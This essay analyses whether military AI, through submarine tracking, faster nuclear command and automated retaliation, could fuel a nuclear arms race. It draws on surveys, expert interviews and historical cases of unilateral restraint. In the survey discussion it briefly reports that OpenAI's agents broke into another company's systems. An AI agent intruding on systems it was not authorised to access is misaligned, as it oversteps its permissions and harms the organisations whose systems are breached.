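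Fear of a capability can drive a build-up even if the capability never works, because planners may have to choose submarines now that will still be at sea in the 2070s. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi said he did not think the oceans were close to becoming transparent, but that even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms-control expert, was much more worried. He thought the United States could not count on hiding objects as large as submarines for even the next five to ten years, although he would still build the new Columbia class.

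The size of the response depends on how planners treat a small chance of disaster. Suppose the owner of 100 launchers in the earlier example thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival can find 90% of them and a 90% chance that the rival can find only half. It would need about 106 launchers for 60 to survive on average, but 214 for 60 to survive even in the bad case. Most of the build-up to 214 would come from insisting on certainty. If the rival's software later turned out not to work, the launchers would still exist, and the rival might already have responded to them.

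### Speed in warning and command

AI can also affect a nuclear rivalry by changing how much time leaders have to decide whether to launch. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If officers need 10 minutes to detect and confirm it, 5 to gather the leaders, and 10 to send out orders and launch, the leaders have 5 minutes to decide. AI that cut the time to detect and confirm the missile to 5 minutes would give them 10. This would not threaten the rival and might even make it safer, because leaders with more time are less likely to act on a mistake.

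Horowitz worries that AI that speeds up attacks could make a country lose a conventional war so quickly, or lose its leaders so early, that it had no time for a considered decision about nuclear weapons. A country that feared this might plan to launch on warning, or give officers permission in advance to fire. A rival also cannot easily tell whether a country's software is meant to give its own leaders more time to decide or to leave the rival's leaders less. For example, a programme that combines data from many sensors could help a president check a warning or help a general strike first. Each side therefore has reason to speed up its own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in response to something the other may have meant defensively.

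McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues studied these problems for the State Department in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), which included two workshops on how American, Russian and Chinese nuclear forces might interact in about 2035. They concluded that AI could either shorten or lengthen the time available for decisions. They also considered it a danger in itself that AI's effect on the military balance is hard to judge, because leaders base choices on that judgement.

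Faster warning is only useful if it is reliable. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a modern AI system for this task on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. He also worries that a future officer in Petrov's position would trust the machine too much to overrule it.

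Even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days on average, or about every 27 years. If a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, there will be about 36 false alarms for each real one. An alarm during a severe crisis would be more credible, but leaders would also have the strongest reason to act quickly then.

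In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into nuclear command in search of what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". Public evidence shows that all three are interested, but not that any of them is changing its nuclear command in response to another. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to say whether AI is making nuclear forces more or less stable.

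He also gives reasons to expect caution. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and leaders usually want to control whether a war escalates. He expects states that are confident in their second strike to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. If he is right, a state that fears its hidden missiles could be found is more likely to automate hastily. A state that learned to track its rival's launchers might therefore lead the rival to speed up its nuclear command as well as build more missiles.

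Horowitz thinks the danger will also change as a technology matures. People tend to expect too much of it at first, when they are most likely to trust a bad warning. Later they may trust it too little. A state that adopts AI early for fear of being slower would therefore do so when its officers are most likely to be overconfident in it.

### Perimeter and automated retaliation

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, was meant to work. Once someone switched it on, it would use radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then could not communicate with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an official in a protected bunker.

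Most accounts agree on this outline and say that Perimeter could use special rockets to broadcast launch orders. They disagree about how some of it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some of the evidence comes from interviews in the early 1990s with Soviet officials, who may have misremembered details or had reasons to exaggerate. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but outsiders cannot check its present condition. Perimeter did not use machine learning, and in the usual account a person still had to decide to fire.

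In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American equivalent of Russia's automated "dead hand" system because they thought hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones would leave a president too little time to respond. McGuire thinks the United States has much less need for such a system. He argues that Russia has one because its leaders do not trust their people to carry out an order, whereas American crews train to do so and would probably obey. He also says Russia did not build its system to close a "dead hand gap".

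McGuire's remark suggests a weakness in the idea that automated retaliation would start an arms race. If a rival guarantees its retaliation, a state has less reason to attack that rival, but the state's own ability to retaliate is no weaker, so it has little military reason to copy the rival. Weaker states might still adopt such systems for other reasons. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers with advance orders would launch the strike.

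States might also automate their nuclear launches to make their threats more believable. This is the use that most concerns Schwartz and Horowitz. Carrying out a nuclear threat would probably be suicidal, so an adversary may doubt that a leader would do it. Giving the decision to a computer removes part of that doubt, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments.

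All three described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirmed that the system was switched on.

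In the first two experiments, each member of the public read one version. In the third, members of the British Parliament read both versions in random order, because there were too few of them to divide into groups. The results show the effect of automation compared with an ordinary nuclear threat:

| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
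|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out its threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both cases) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia might launch by accident | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to the MPs. The MPs were still less willing to defy an automated threat than an ordinary one, possibly because they were less sure what a computer would do, or because an automated threat would be easier to use as an excuse for backing down. In the first experiment, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the ordinary threat.

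In the second experiment, which was a harder test, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant. The nine-point difference among the MPs amounts to only about ten people. The researchers also told everyone that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to decide whether to believe Putin. None of the respondents was deciding in a real crisis.

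The result most relevant to arms races may be that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament in the first experiment. This may be because a Russian nuclear threat, automated or not, already pushed opinion close to its limit. The MPs did not answer the questions about spending and disarmament. The experiments give some reason to think a leader could gain from an automated threat, but no evidence that other countries would build more weapons in response.

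### Causes of the current build-ups

No public evidence traces any current nuclear expansion mainly to AI. Missile defence is a better-documented cause of Russia's new weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, underwater drone and hypersonic gliders as ways around missile defences, and Putin presented several of them in 2018 as a response to American defences. The underwater drone, Poseidon, would need some autonomy to cross an ocean, but that is not the reason for building it. Much of the American programme replaces ageing missiles, submarines and bombers, and American officials who want more weapons mostly point to China's and Russia's arsenals.

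China's buildup is harder to explain. In 2021 outside researchers used satellite images to find about 300 new missile silos in its northern deserts. Chinese officials had objected to American missile defences since before 2002, when the United States left the treaty limiting them. They also had reason to fear accurate conventional weapons, which might destroy Chinese missiles without a nuclear strike. Status probably mattered too. In 2012 Xi Jinping described the missile force as a support for China's position as a great power. A larger arsenal could also discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan.

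AI is unlikely to be the main reason China built the silos, because China must have planned them before 2021, when AI was much less capable and there was little sign that anyone could use it to find missiles reliably. But the PLA was already writing about AI after AlphaGo's victory in 2016, so its planners could have been preparing for a future threat. CNAS treats China's nuclear growth and the progress of military AI as concurrent trends, without claiming that one caused the other.

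China's choice of silos also doesn't show whether better surveillance drove its buildup. Silos seem an odd response to surveillance, because they cannot move and satellites found these easily. But if China feared that the United States would soon track its mobile launchers, mobility would protect them less, and hundreds of hardened silos would at least force an attacker to use many warheads. Silos also make sense for a country that wants to launch on warning or build a large force quickly.

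Outsiders also cannot infer the cause of a build-up from its size. Suppose a country wants 30 warheads to reach their targets, and its rival has no missile defences and the original 50% chance of finding each launcher. The country needs 50 launchers. If the rival then builds defences that stop half of the missiles, the country needs 100. If the rival instead improves its software enough to find 90% of the launchers, the country needs about 107. Outsiders who counted the launchers could not tell which of the two had happened. If both happened, the country would need 214, and neither cause alone would explain the total.

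If China grew more afraid of AI, the change would probably be easier to detect in how it hides its missiles than in how many it has. China might buy more decoys, vary its launchers' routes, jam more satellites and put false data where American software would find it. It would try to keep much of this secret, and an American analyst who noticed a new decoy programme would still have to work out whether China was worried about AI or about better cameras.

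## Why military planners may rank the danger low

Nuclear planners have reason to worry about AI if it could push nuclear powers to build more weapons. Public evidence from 2026 suggests that the Pentagon treats AI as a minor nuclear problem. But this evidence comes mostly from outside experts, former officials and commanders speaking to Congress, and little of it deals directly with an arms race.

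### What practitioners fear

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology put more than 70 questions to 111 American practitioners and experts. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council, and 87% had worked for the US government (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

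Everyone ranked the threats that AI poses to the United States and the dangers of using it in the armed forces. A group of 42, mostly experts on defence or on weapons of mass destruction, also chose to answer questions about nuclear weapons:

| Question | Who answered | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top three AI threats to US national security | Everyone | Misuse by adversaries (72%), automated disinformation (51%), security flaws in AI systems (39%), people gradually ceding control to AI (39%) |
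| Top three worries about military AI | Everyone | Decisions speeding up beyond human command (62%) |
| Top three AI risks to nuclear weapons systems | Nuclear group | Wrong or ambiguous warnings and advice from AI (62%), automation bias under time pressure (62%), AI that people cannot interpret (52%) |
| Concern about an arms race over AI in NC3 | Nuclear group | At least moderately concerned (72%) |

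Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Among worries about military AI, weapons that kill without human approval ranked second, and adversaries' AI eroding America's technological lead ranked third.

A nuclear arms race is not among the leading answers to any of the ranking questions, and the Institute's written findings do not mention it as an option in the two that everyone answered. The 72% comes from a separate question about how concerned people were. Someone can be moderately concerned about ten dangers at once, so this figure does not show where an arms race would rank, but it does suggest that experts do not dismiss the danger.

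The arms-race question covered only competition over AI in NC3, not cases where a state builds more missiles because it fears AI could find the ones it has. On a broader question, 76% of the nuclear group expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 12% expected no significant change.

In their written answers, the nuclear group mostly feared an unintended war. One respondent described a false warning that speeds up decisions in a crisis and contributes to nuclear escalation. Another worried that a weaker state would build an AI-enabled "dead hand" that would malfunction. Half of the group thought the risks of putting current or near-term AI into NC3 outweighed the benefits, while 21% viewed the idea positively.

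The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI. The Institute recruited through professional networks and respondents' own suggestions, and 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, supported the project. A planner who never thinks about AI would have had little reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions, even for $150. All respondents also saw the possible answers in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

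The Institute wanted to reach military planners but did not report how many it reached. About 35% of respondents listed defence, command and control or weapons as an area of expertise, compared with 55% for technology or technology policy. Of those with government experience, 47% had served at the Pentagon, but they might have written policy or bought software there without deciding how many missiles the country needs. In the nuclear group, 72% is only about 30 people, and even a random sample the size of that group would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. All respondents were based in the United States, so the results don't cover Chinese or Russian planners.

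The survey also closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili was sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the answers. Such incidents might have made respondents more worried about losing control of AI, but it is less obvious that they would have changed views on a nuclear arms race.

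### What insiders report

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that putting AI into nuclear operations was one concern among many at the Pentagon and was "clearly taking a back seat". This is weaker evidence than it seems that planners rank the danger low, because the interviewer had asked whether nuclear AI was a priority for the department, and they replied by describing where the department was adopting AI. They did not discuss how much it feared that rivals would adopt nuclear AI too.

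If Scharre and Depp are right, the low priority is partly good news, because China and Russia have less to react to when the Pentagon is not rushing to automate its nuclear systems. They also said that some work had continued, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, but he left government more than a decade ago.

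Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire left government more recently. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi said that people who work on nuclear weapons generally answer questions about AI by saying they have "a lot of other problems". He recalled that most of them had not understood how AI would apply to their work or why it would change much.

McGuire said that in mid-2021, while working at the White House, he suggested that the United States state that it would not use AI to make nuclear decisions. He said Pentagon officials found the idea strange and wondered why anyone would do it. McGuire thinks a version of it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because officials had more important things to argue about.

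McGuire also said that AI making the decision to use nuclear weapons is now a high-level risk that "everyone thinks about daily". His remark doesn't show that anyone thinks daily about an arms race. His "everyone" may also be a fairly small group, because he had moved from nuclear weapons to emerging technology, where people discuss AI constantly, while Vaddi had stayed in nuclear policy.

Vaddi did predict a significant competition over AI under the sea, with consequences for nuclear deterrence, but he did not attribute that forecast to planners. Both men had worked on arms control, so their accounts of Pentagon planners are second-hand.

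### What commanders and agencies put first

Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, is probably the most senior nuclear planner who speaks regularly in public. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 26 March 2026, he said his command's fundamental challenge was to deter several nuclear competitors at once while adapting to rapid changes in technology (*To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command*, 2026). He did not include AI among the five areas where he saw those changes most clearly, which were cyber, threats to American satellites, competition over the electromagnetic spectrum, new kinds of missile, and supply chains.

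Two senators and two commanders gave opening statements that day. They worried about a nuclear arms race, but none of them mentioned AI. Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, expected China's arsenal to overtake America's by the early 2030s. Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, said that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired, and warned that an unconstrained arms competition would serve nobody's interest.

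Opening statements are short, and both commanders also submitted longer written statements. Correll may also have had AI in mind when he mentioned cyber or new missiles. In August, while stressing the importance of controlling information, he included AI among the technologies that extend the effects of war beyond the battlefield, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026).

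The intelligence agencies seem to rank AI much higher. ODNI released their latest annual threat assessment on 18 March (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). According to Kozlowskyj's summary, *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), the agencies regard AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the primary components of national power, and China as the most prominent competitor. On this view, the United States has to win a contest over AI, which is a different concern from nuclear powers alarming each other into building more weapons.

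Wicker complained at the hearing that the Pentagon's current National Defense Strategy did not address space and nuclear threats with nearly enough urgency. He wants to spend more on nuclear forces, so he would probably say the same of many strategies. But if he is right about this one, planners are giving too little attention to nuclear threats in general, and a nuclear danger that involves AI gets only a share of that attention.

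The public record therefore supports a fairly narrow version of the claim. American nuclear commanders do not present AI as a leading cause of a nuclear arms race, and people who have worked with planners remember them being busy with other things. Most specialists who are asked directly about such a race are worried.

### Late missiles and growing rivals

The simplest explanation is that planners have more urgent work. Vaddi listed some of it on ChinaTalk: deciding how many more weapons the United States needs, dealing with programmes that are late or over budget, and responding to the numbers and types of adversaries' weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on Strategic Command similarly lists modernisation and the prospect of two nuclear peers among the main issues for Congress.

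These problems are large. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that operating, maintaining and modernising American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In 2024 the Pentagon raised its estimate for Sentinel, the new land-based missile, to about $141 billion, 81% more than its 2020 estimate. Correll agreed with Wicker that the move to new missiles, submarines and bombers would take the next 15 years. The old ones have to keep working in the meantime. A planner who neglects them could leave the country with fewer usable weapons in 2035 and be blamed for it.

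This explanation has the best evidence, because it comes from someone who dealt with these officials and it matches what commanders tell Congress. Its weakness is that AI is part of the same problem. Planners cannot decide how many submarines to buy without assuming how easily an enemy will find them. McGuire made this point about decisions that will last 30 to 50 years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Modernising NC3 likewise means deciding now where AI will go in it. Planners who put AI off until the new weapons are ready will already have relied on assumptions about it.

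### Accidents and human control

Officials may also take AI seriously but think of it mainly as a cause of accidents. Vaddi recalled that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review dealt with AI in a paragraph on unintended escalation, which also considered what would happen if a nuclear weapon went off by mistake. The nuclear group similarly put faulty advice and automation bias at the top in its answers to the Institute for Security and Technology.

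This affects which solutions people look for. A state can reduce accidents on its own by testing its software, training its officers and keeping people in charge, but slowing an arms race usually depends on what a rival does. Respondents as a whole rated testing as the most effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe and international coordination as the least effective.

But a race can cause an accident, because competition over faster warning leaves less time to notice a mistake. Respondents who feared automation bias under time pressure, or decisions made too fast for human command, may have been worrying about an arms race without calling it one. An officer could also trust a faulty warning when no rival had any AI, so it would be wrong to count all of these respondents as worried about a race. The nuclear group did not think a state could deal with everything alone either, since 72% supported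 confidence-building measures on AI that need a rival's cooperation, such as sharing information about its use in NC3.

Planners may think the rule that humans must control nuclear use has already settled the matter. Of all the survey's respondents, 96% said humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not control NC3 autonomously. Vaddi noted that a Pentagon spokesperson had recently confirmed the policy and that Congress had restated it in law. An official trying to rescue a delayed missile programme could reasonably conclude that somebody else had dealt with AI.

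The rule covers less than this official might think. McGuire complained that people often misquote it as "no AI in NC3". He called that profoundly wrong because he wants AI throughout the systems that detect an attack. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting.

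Vaddi gave an example of what the rule could allow in the future. A president approves a plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and hit their targets without further approval. A human would have decided to attack, but Chinese planners would still have good reason to hide or build more missiles.

The survey gives some evidence that the rule has not made people complacent. Nearly everyone endorsed the rule, and most of the nuclear group still worried about an arms race. Complacency is more likely among officials who rarely deal with AI, but the Institute's sample contains few of them.

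### Fear of coming second

Some planners may expect a race and think the danger lies in losing it. Pete Hegseth's January strategy openly takes this view of military AI, warning about the risks of moving too slowly. The clearest evidence in nuclear planning comes from Vaddi, who could imagine countries agreeing, in calmer times, not to threaten each other's submarines. But because the United States plans for counterforce attacks, he thought it would not want to give up better ways of finding submarines and would want to keep pace with its rivals or stay ahead of them.

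For a planner with this job, software that finds Chinese submarines is a success. The planner may treat the possibility that China will respond by building more submarines as a reason to buy better sensors, and never list it as a danger. Low concern about an arms race would then result from the strategy, and more information about AI would not change it. A planner who learned that the software worked better than expected would probably want more of it.

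The wider national security community is more divided than this explanation implies. Among the Institute's respondents, 38% favoured a balance between speed and safety in developing AI, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Most (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. Written answers ranged from calls to win the competition to calls to move resources into arms control even if the United States lost some capability.

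Those results are weak evidence about planners, since people who do not have to meet a requirement may find restraint more attractive. The fear of coming second also applies more to some uses of AI than to others. It gives a planner a reason to want better tracking but not automated retaliation.

### Equipment, budgets and offices

Several survey respondents blamed the way the government thinks about AI. One wrote that officials treat AI as "a tool to acquire" when it is already changing deterrence, escalation and the time available for decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, and Philip Reiner, the Institute's chief executive, took up this criticism in their foreword, where they urged the government to rethink how it would fight rather than just buy better versions of what it has.

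Military planners may rank the danger low because they think about AI as buyers. An official buying equipment has to ask whether it works, what it costs and when it will arrive, but not normally how China will respond. The Pentagon priorities that Scharre and Depp describe, such as planning software and back-office systems, fit this explanation because a department buys them to do its existing work faster. The survey's written answers on what would help or hinder military AI also fit, since they focused on staff skills, incompatible data and slow purchasing. However, the Institute had asked what would make the adoption of AI succeed, so respondents were likely to answer as buyers.

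It is also unclear how common this attitude is. The Institute reported that "some responses" made the criticism, without giving a number, and the critics were describing other people's attitudes. The critics may also be wrong about many uses, since software that schedules repairs, for example, is just a tool. Treating something as a purchase makes it easier to overlook how rivals will react, but planners can still take that reaction into account. The Pentagon buys missiles as equipment too, and its officials have argued for decades about how rivals will react to them.

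Planners may also rank the danger low because it seems too far away. The Pentagon plans its spending five years at a time, and the plan that accompanied the 2027 request runs to 2031. Vaddi suggested that nuclear planners might see benefits in more autonomous delivery systems over something like 30 years. Funding for a problem in 2050 is hard to defend when another programme will run out of money next spring.

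Yet nuclear planners already have to look decades ahead when they buy submarines. The Institute's respondents' median guess for when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032, one year after the current spending plan ends, and 80% expected it by 2035. One respondent wrote that officials "think they have time to act, react, and plan".

Even if that forecast is right, a capable AI system would still need sensors in the water to find submarines, and navies take years to install those. McGuire's fear that submarines may soon be easy to find is at the pessimistic end of the range of views. The length of the budget cycle is probably a better explanation for why planners have not yet funded a response than for why they would not worry.

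Responsibility for the problem is also spread across the government. Strategic Command plans how to use nuclear weapons, but the navy and air force buy most of them, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the services' budgets fund some of the command's capabilities. Intelligence agencies assess what rivals are building, diplomats negotiate, and other offices buy AI. An arms race that began with American image-recognition software and ended with more Chinese missiles would involve all of them, but each could see it as another's responsibility.

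Expertise is similarly divided. Vaddi admitted that he could not keep up with McGuire in a conversation about what AI can do for nuclear policy, and he thought many nuclear specialists now working on AI could not either. Almost nobody in the survey's nuclear group thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

Divided responsibility may slow the response to a danger that officials have recognised, but it is a weak explanation for their failing to recognise an AI-enabled nuclear arms race as a danger. No witness has said that officials overlooked the danger because responsibility was divided; that is an inference from how the government is organised. In 2018 the Pentagon made the head of Strategic Command responsible for NC3 as a whole, so there is an obvious official to handle competition over AI in NC3. Congress has since provided for a Pentagon steering committee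 on the future of AI. Responsibility for cyber threats is just as divided, yet Correll still put them first in his list.

### Priority, probability and survival

All these explanations concern attention, and a planner can give a danger little attention while thinking it likely. Suppose a nuclear planning office can take on one extra project. It estimates a 60% chance that a missile programme will run late and cause 10 units of harm, and a 50% chance that an AI-enabled arms race will cause 50 units. A project to keep the missile programme on schedule would halve the first chance, while a project to prevent the arms race could at best reduce the second to 48%.

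| | Expected harm without the project | Reduction from the project |
|---|---|---|
| Late missile programme | 6 | 3 |
| AI-enabled arms race | 25 | 1 |

The office should work on the missile, although it expects about four times as much harm from the arms race. If it learned of a measure that would cut the chance of a race to 40%, the expected harm would fall by 5 units, and it should switch to the arms race. In this case the arms race ranks low because the planners see little they can do about it.

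Respondents to the survey could believe in a danger without giving it priority. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 87% thought that AI could work out sensitive information from public or commercially available data, but only 6% put this among their top three threats.

A planner may instead rank an arms race low because they think it improbable. They might believe that China is building missiles for reasons unrelated to AI, as much of the evidence suggests, and would build the same number whatever software the United States had. New intelligence linking a Chinese programme to American tracking software should change this planner's mind. It should have much less effect on the planners in the example, who already expect a race and can't see how to stop it.

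Other planners may have studied the technology and concluded that hidden forces will stay hidden. Vaddi came close to this conclusion when he doubted that the oceans would become transparent, though he did not dismiss the risk. Commanders have not publicly made such a judgement about AI. Correll told the Senate that the country's nuclear forces were safe, secure, effective and credible, but he was describing their current state and based his confidence largely on the people who run them.

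To tell these views apart, a researcher would have to ask serving planners separately how likely an AI-enabled nuclear arms race is, how much harm it would do, whether their forces would survive it and what they would give up to prevent it. The Institute's question about concern came closest, but people who disagreed on all four points could have given the same answer.

Confidence in survival is also an incomplete reason to rank the danger low, because American planners are mostly judging American forces, and China's submarines are easier to find. An American planner could be right that no rival will find the American submarines and still be wrong to expect no arms race, because the number of missiles China builds depends on whether China trusts its own submarines to survive.

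## What earlier acts of one-sided restraint achieved

Military planners would have less to fear from an arms race if their government could slow it by holding back first. Governments have tried this several times since 1906. Some rivals responded in kind within days, one signed a treaty and secretly broke it, and others kept building.

### Osgood's plan

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse an arms race, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it wants to lower tension, then takes a series of small steps alone. It invites the rival to respond but does not make the first steps depend on a response. It carries out each step on schedule, keeps going for a while even if the rival does nothing, and takes bigger risks only once the rival has begun to reciprocate. The steps should vary and can include cultural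 exchanges as well as disarmament. Osgood wanted the side taking these steps to keep its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons throughout, which would make the early risks tolerable.

Persistence matters because a single friendly move can fail to produce lasting cooperation. Suppose two hostile states each copy the other's move from the year before. If A makes one friendly move and then goes back to copying, B is friendly the next year, but A is hostile again by then, and the two keep alternating without ever being friendly in the same year. If A is friendly two years in a row, B is friendly in the second year and both stay friendly from then on. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff point out in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* that the rival must also be able to tell the initiatives apart from ordinary friendly replies.

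Osgood's plan makes predictions that can be tested against history. A series of steps should work better than one gesture, and the rival's response may come late but should grow as the steps do. The plan should fail against a rival that builds more when the other side is weak, like the opportunist in Richardson's model, but a state using the plan should lose little if it stops before the steps get large.

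### Britain's battleships, 1906–08

Britain's new Liberal government wanted to save money and to have something to offer at the peace conference due in The Hague in 1907. The previous government had planned to start building four large armoured ships a year, but in July 1906 the Liberals cut that year's number to three. They said they would start only two the following year, and add a third ship if the conference failed to agree on limiting arms.

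Britain gave up little by making this cut. It had just built HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every other afloat, and Germany did not start its first comparable ship until the summer of 1907. The Royal Navy's leaders accepted the smaller programme. Germany could also check that the cut was real, because Parliament debated the naval budget in public and nobody could hide a battleship under construction.

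Germany refused to discuss arms limits at The Hague, and the conference only recommended that governments study the question. Britain went ahead with the third ship. In early 1908 the German parliament passed a naval law that shortened the service life of battleships from 25 years to 20. Old ships now needed replacing sooner, so Germany would start four large ships a year instead of three until 1911. Britain started only two in its 1908 programme, but became alarmed and ordered eight in 1909.

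Germany had reasons to build that had little to do with the British cut, even though the sequence looks like exploitation. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, had been working since the 1890s towards a large fleet with automatic replacements, and a popular navy league was pressing for more. *Dreadnought* had also made the older German ships obsolete. Britain had the best battleship, so its proposal to limit navies looked in Berlin like an attempt to preserve its lead. Germany might well have passed much the same law even if Britain had kept to four ships a year.

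### Kennedy and atmospheric testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests that included the most powerful bomb ever exploded. When President Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, he made a more limited promise that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

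Kennedy gave up little at the time, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could keep testing underground. The Soviet Union could easily check his promise, because explosions in the air spread radioactive debris that other countries can collect.

The Soviets responded quickly. Newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full, the government stopped jamming the Voice of America, and on 20 June the two countries agreed to set up a hotline. By 25 July they and Britain had agreed on the text of a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that these events showed Osgood's plan working. In Schneider and colleagues' summary, he claimed that the Soviets reciprocated in proportion to the American proposals, at least in the short run.

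There are other explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, and people in many countries were afraid of fallout. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow, so Khrushchev had decided to negotiate before he heard the pledge. The pledge may have helped the talks along, but it cannot have caused them.

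The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended a health hazard, but the arms race continued. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, and the Soviet Union began a large expansion of its missile force.

### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. His officials doubted that biological weapons were of much use to a country with nuclear weapons, because germs act slowly and their effects depend on the weather. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

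At first the Soviet Union seemed to follow. It had insisted on one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the weapons outright but did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business while helping to develop weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the leak was not officially acknowledged until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

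The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a rival breaking its word, but it is less clear that American restraint encouraged the cheating. The programme dated from the 1920s, and leading Soviet biologists had their own reason to press for its expansion, since military money would let them catch up in genetics. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Soviet visitors could have seen the American government close its weapons plants, but that would not have ruled out a secret laboratory elsewhere. The lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat, and it also made it hard for the United States to prove that it was not cheating.

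### Gorbachev's test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and asked the United States to do the same. He first promised to hold off until the end of the year, then extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after nearly 19 months.

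The Soviet moratorium was a greater sacrifice than Kennedy's pledge, because it covered underground tests and the United States kept testing. American officials replied that the Soviets had tested heavily just beforehand, so a pause did them little harm. They also doubted that the United States could detect small Soviet explosions. In July 1986 Gorbachev let a private team of American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which partly answered the doubts about detection. But the Reagan administration also said that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, so better monitoring alone would not have persuaded it to stop.

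Osgood would have expected a late response, and a partial one came. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union kept to its halt, but Congress dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. Formal talks on testing began in November 1987, and in 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The talks dealt mainly with verifying older limits on the size of tests, which Reagan had wanted to discuss all along.

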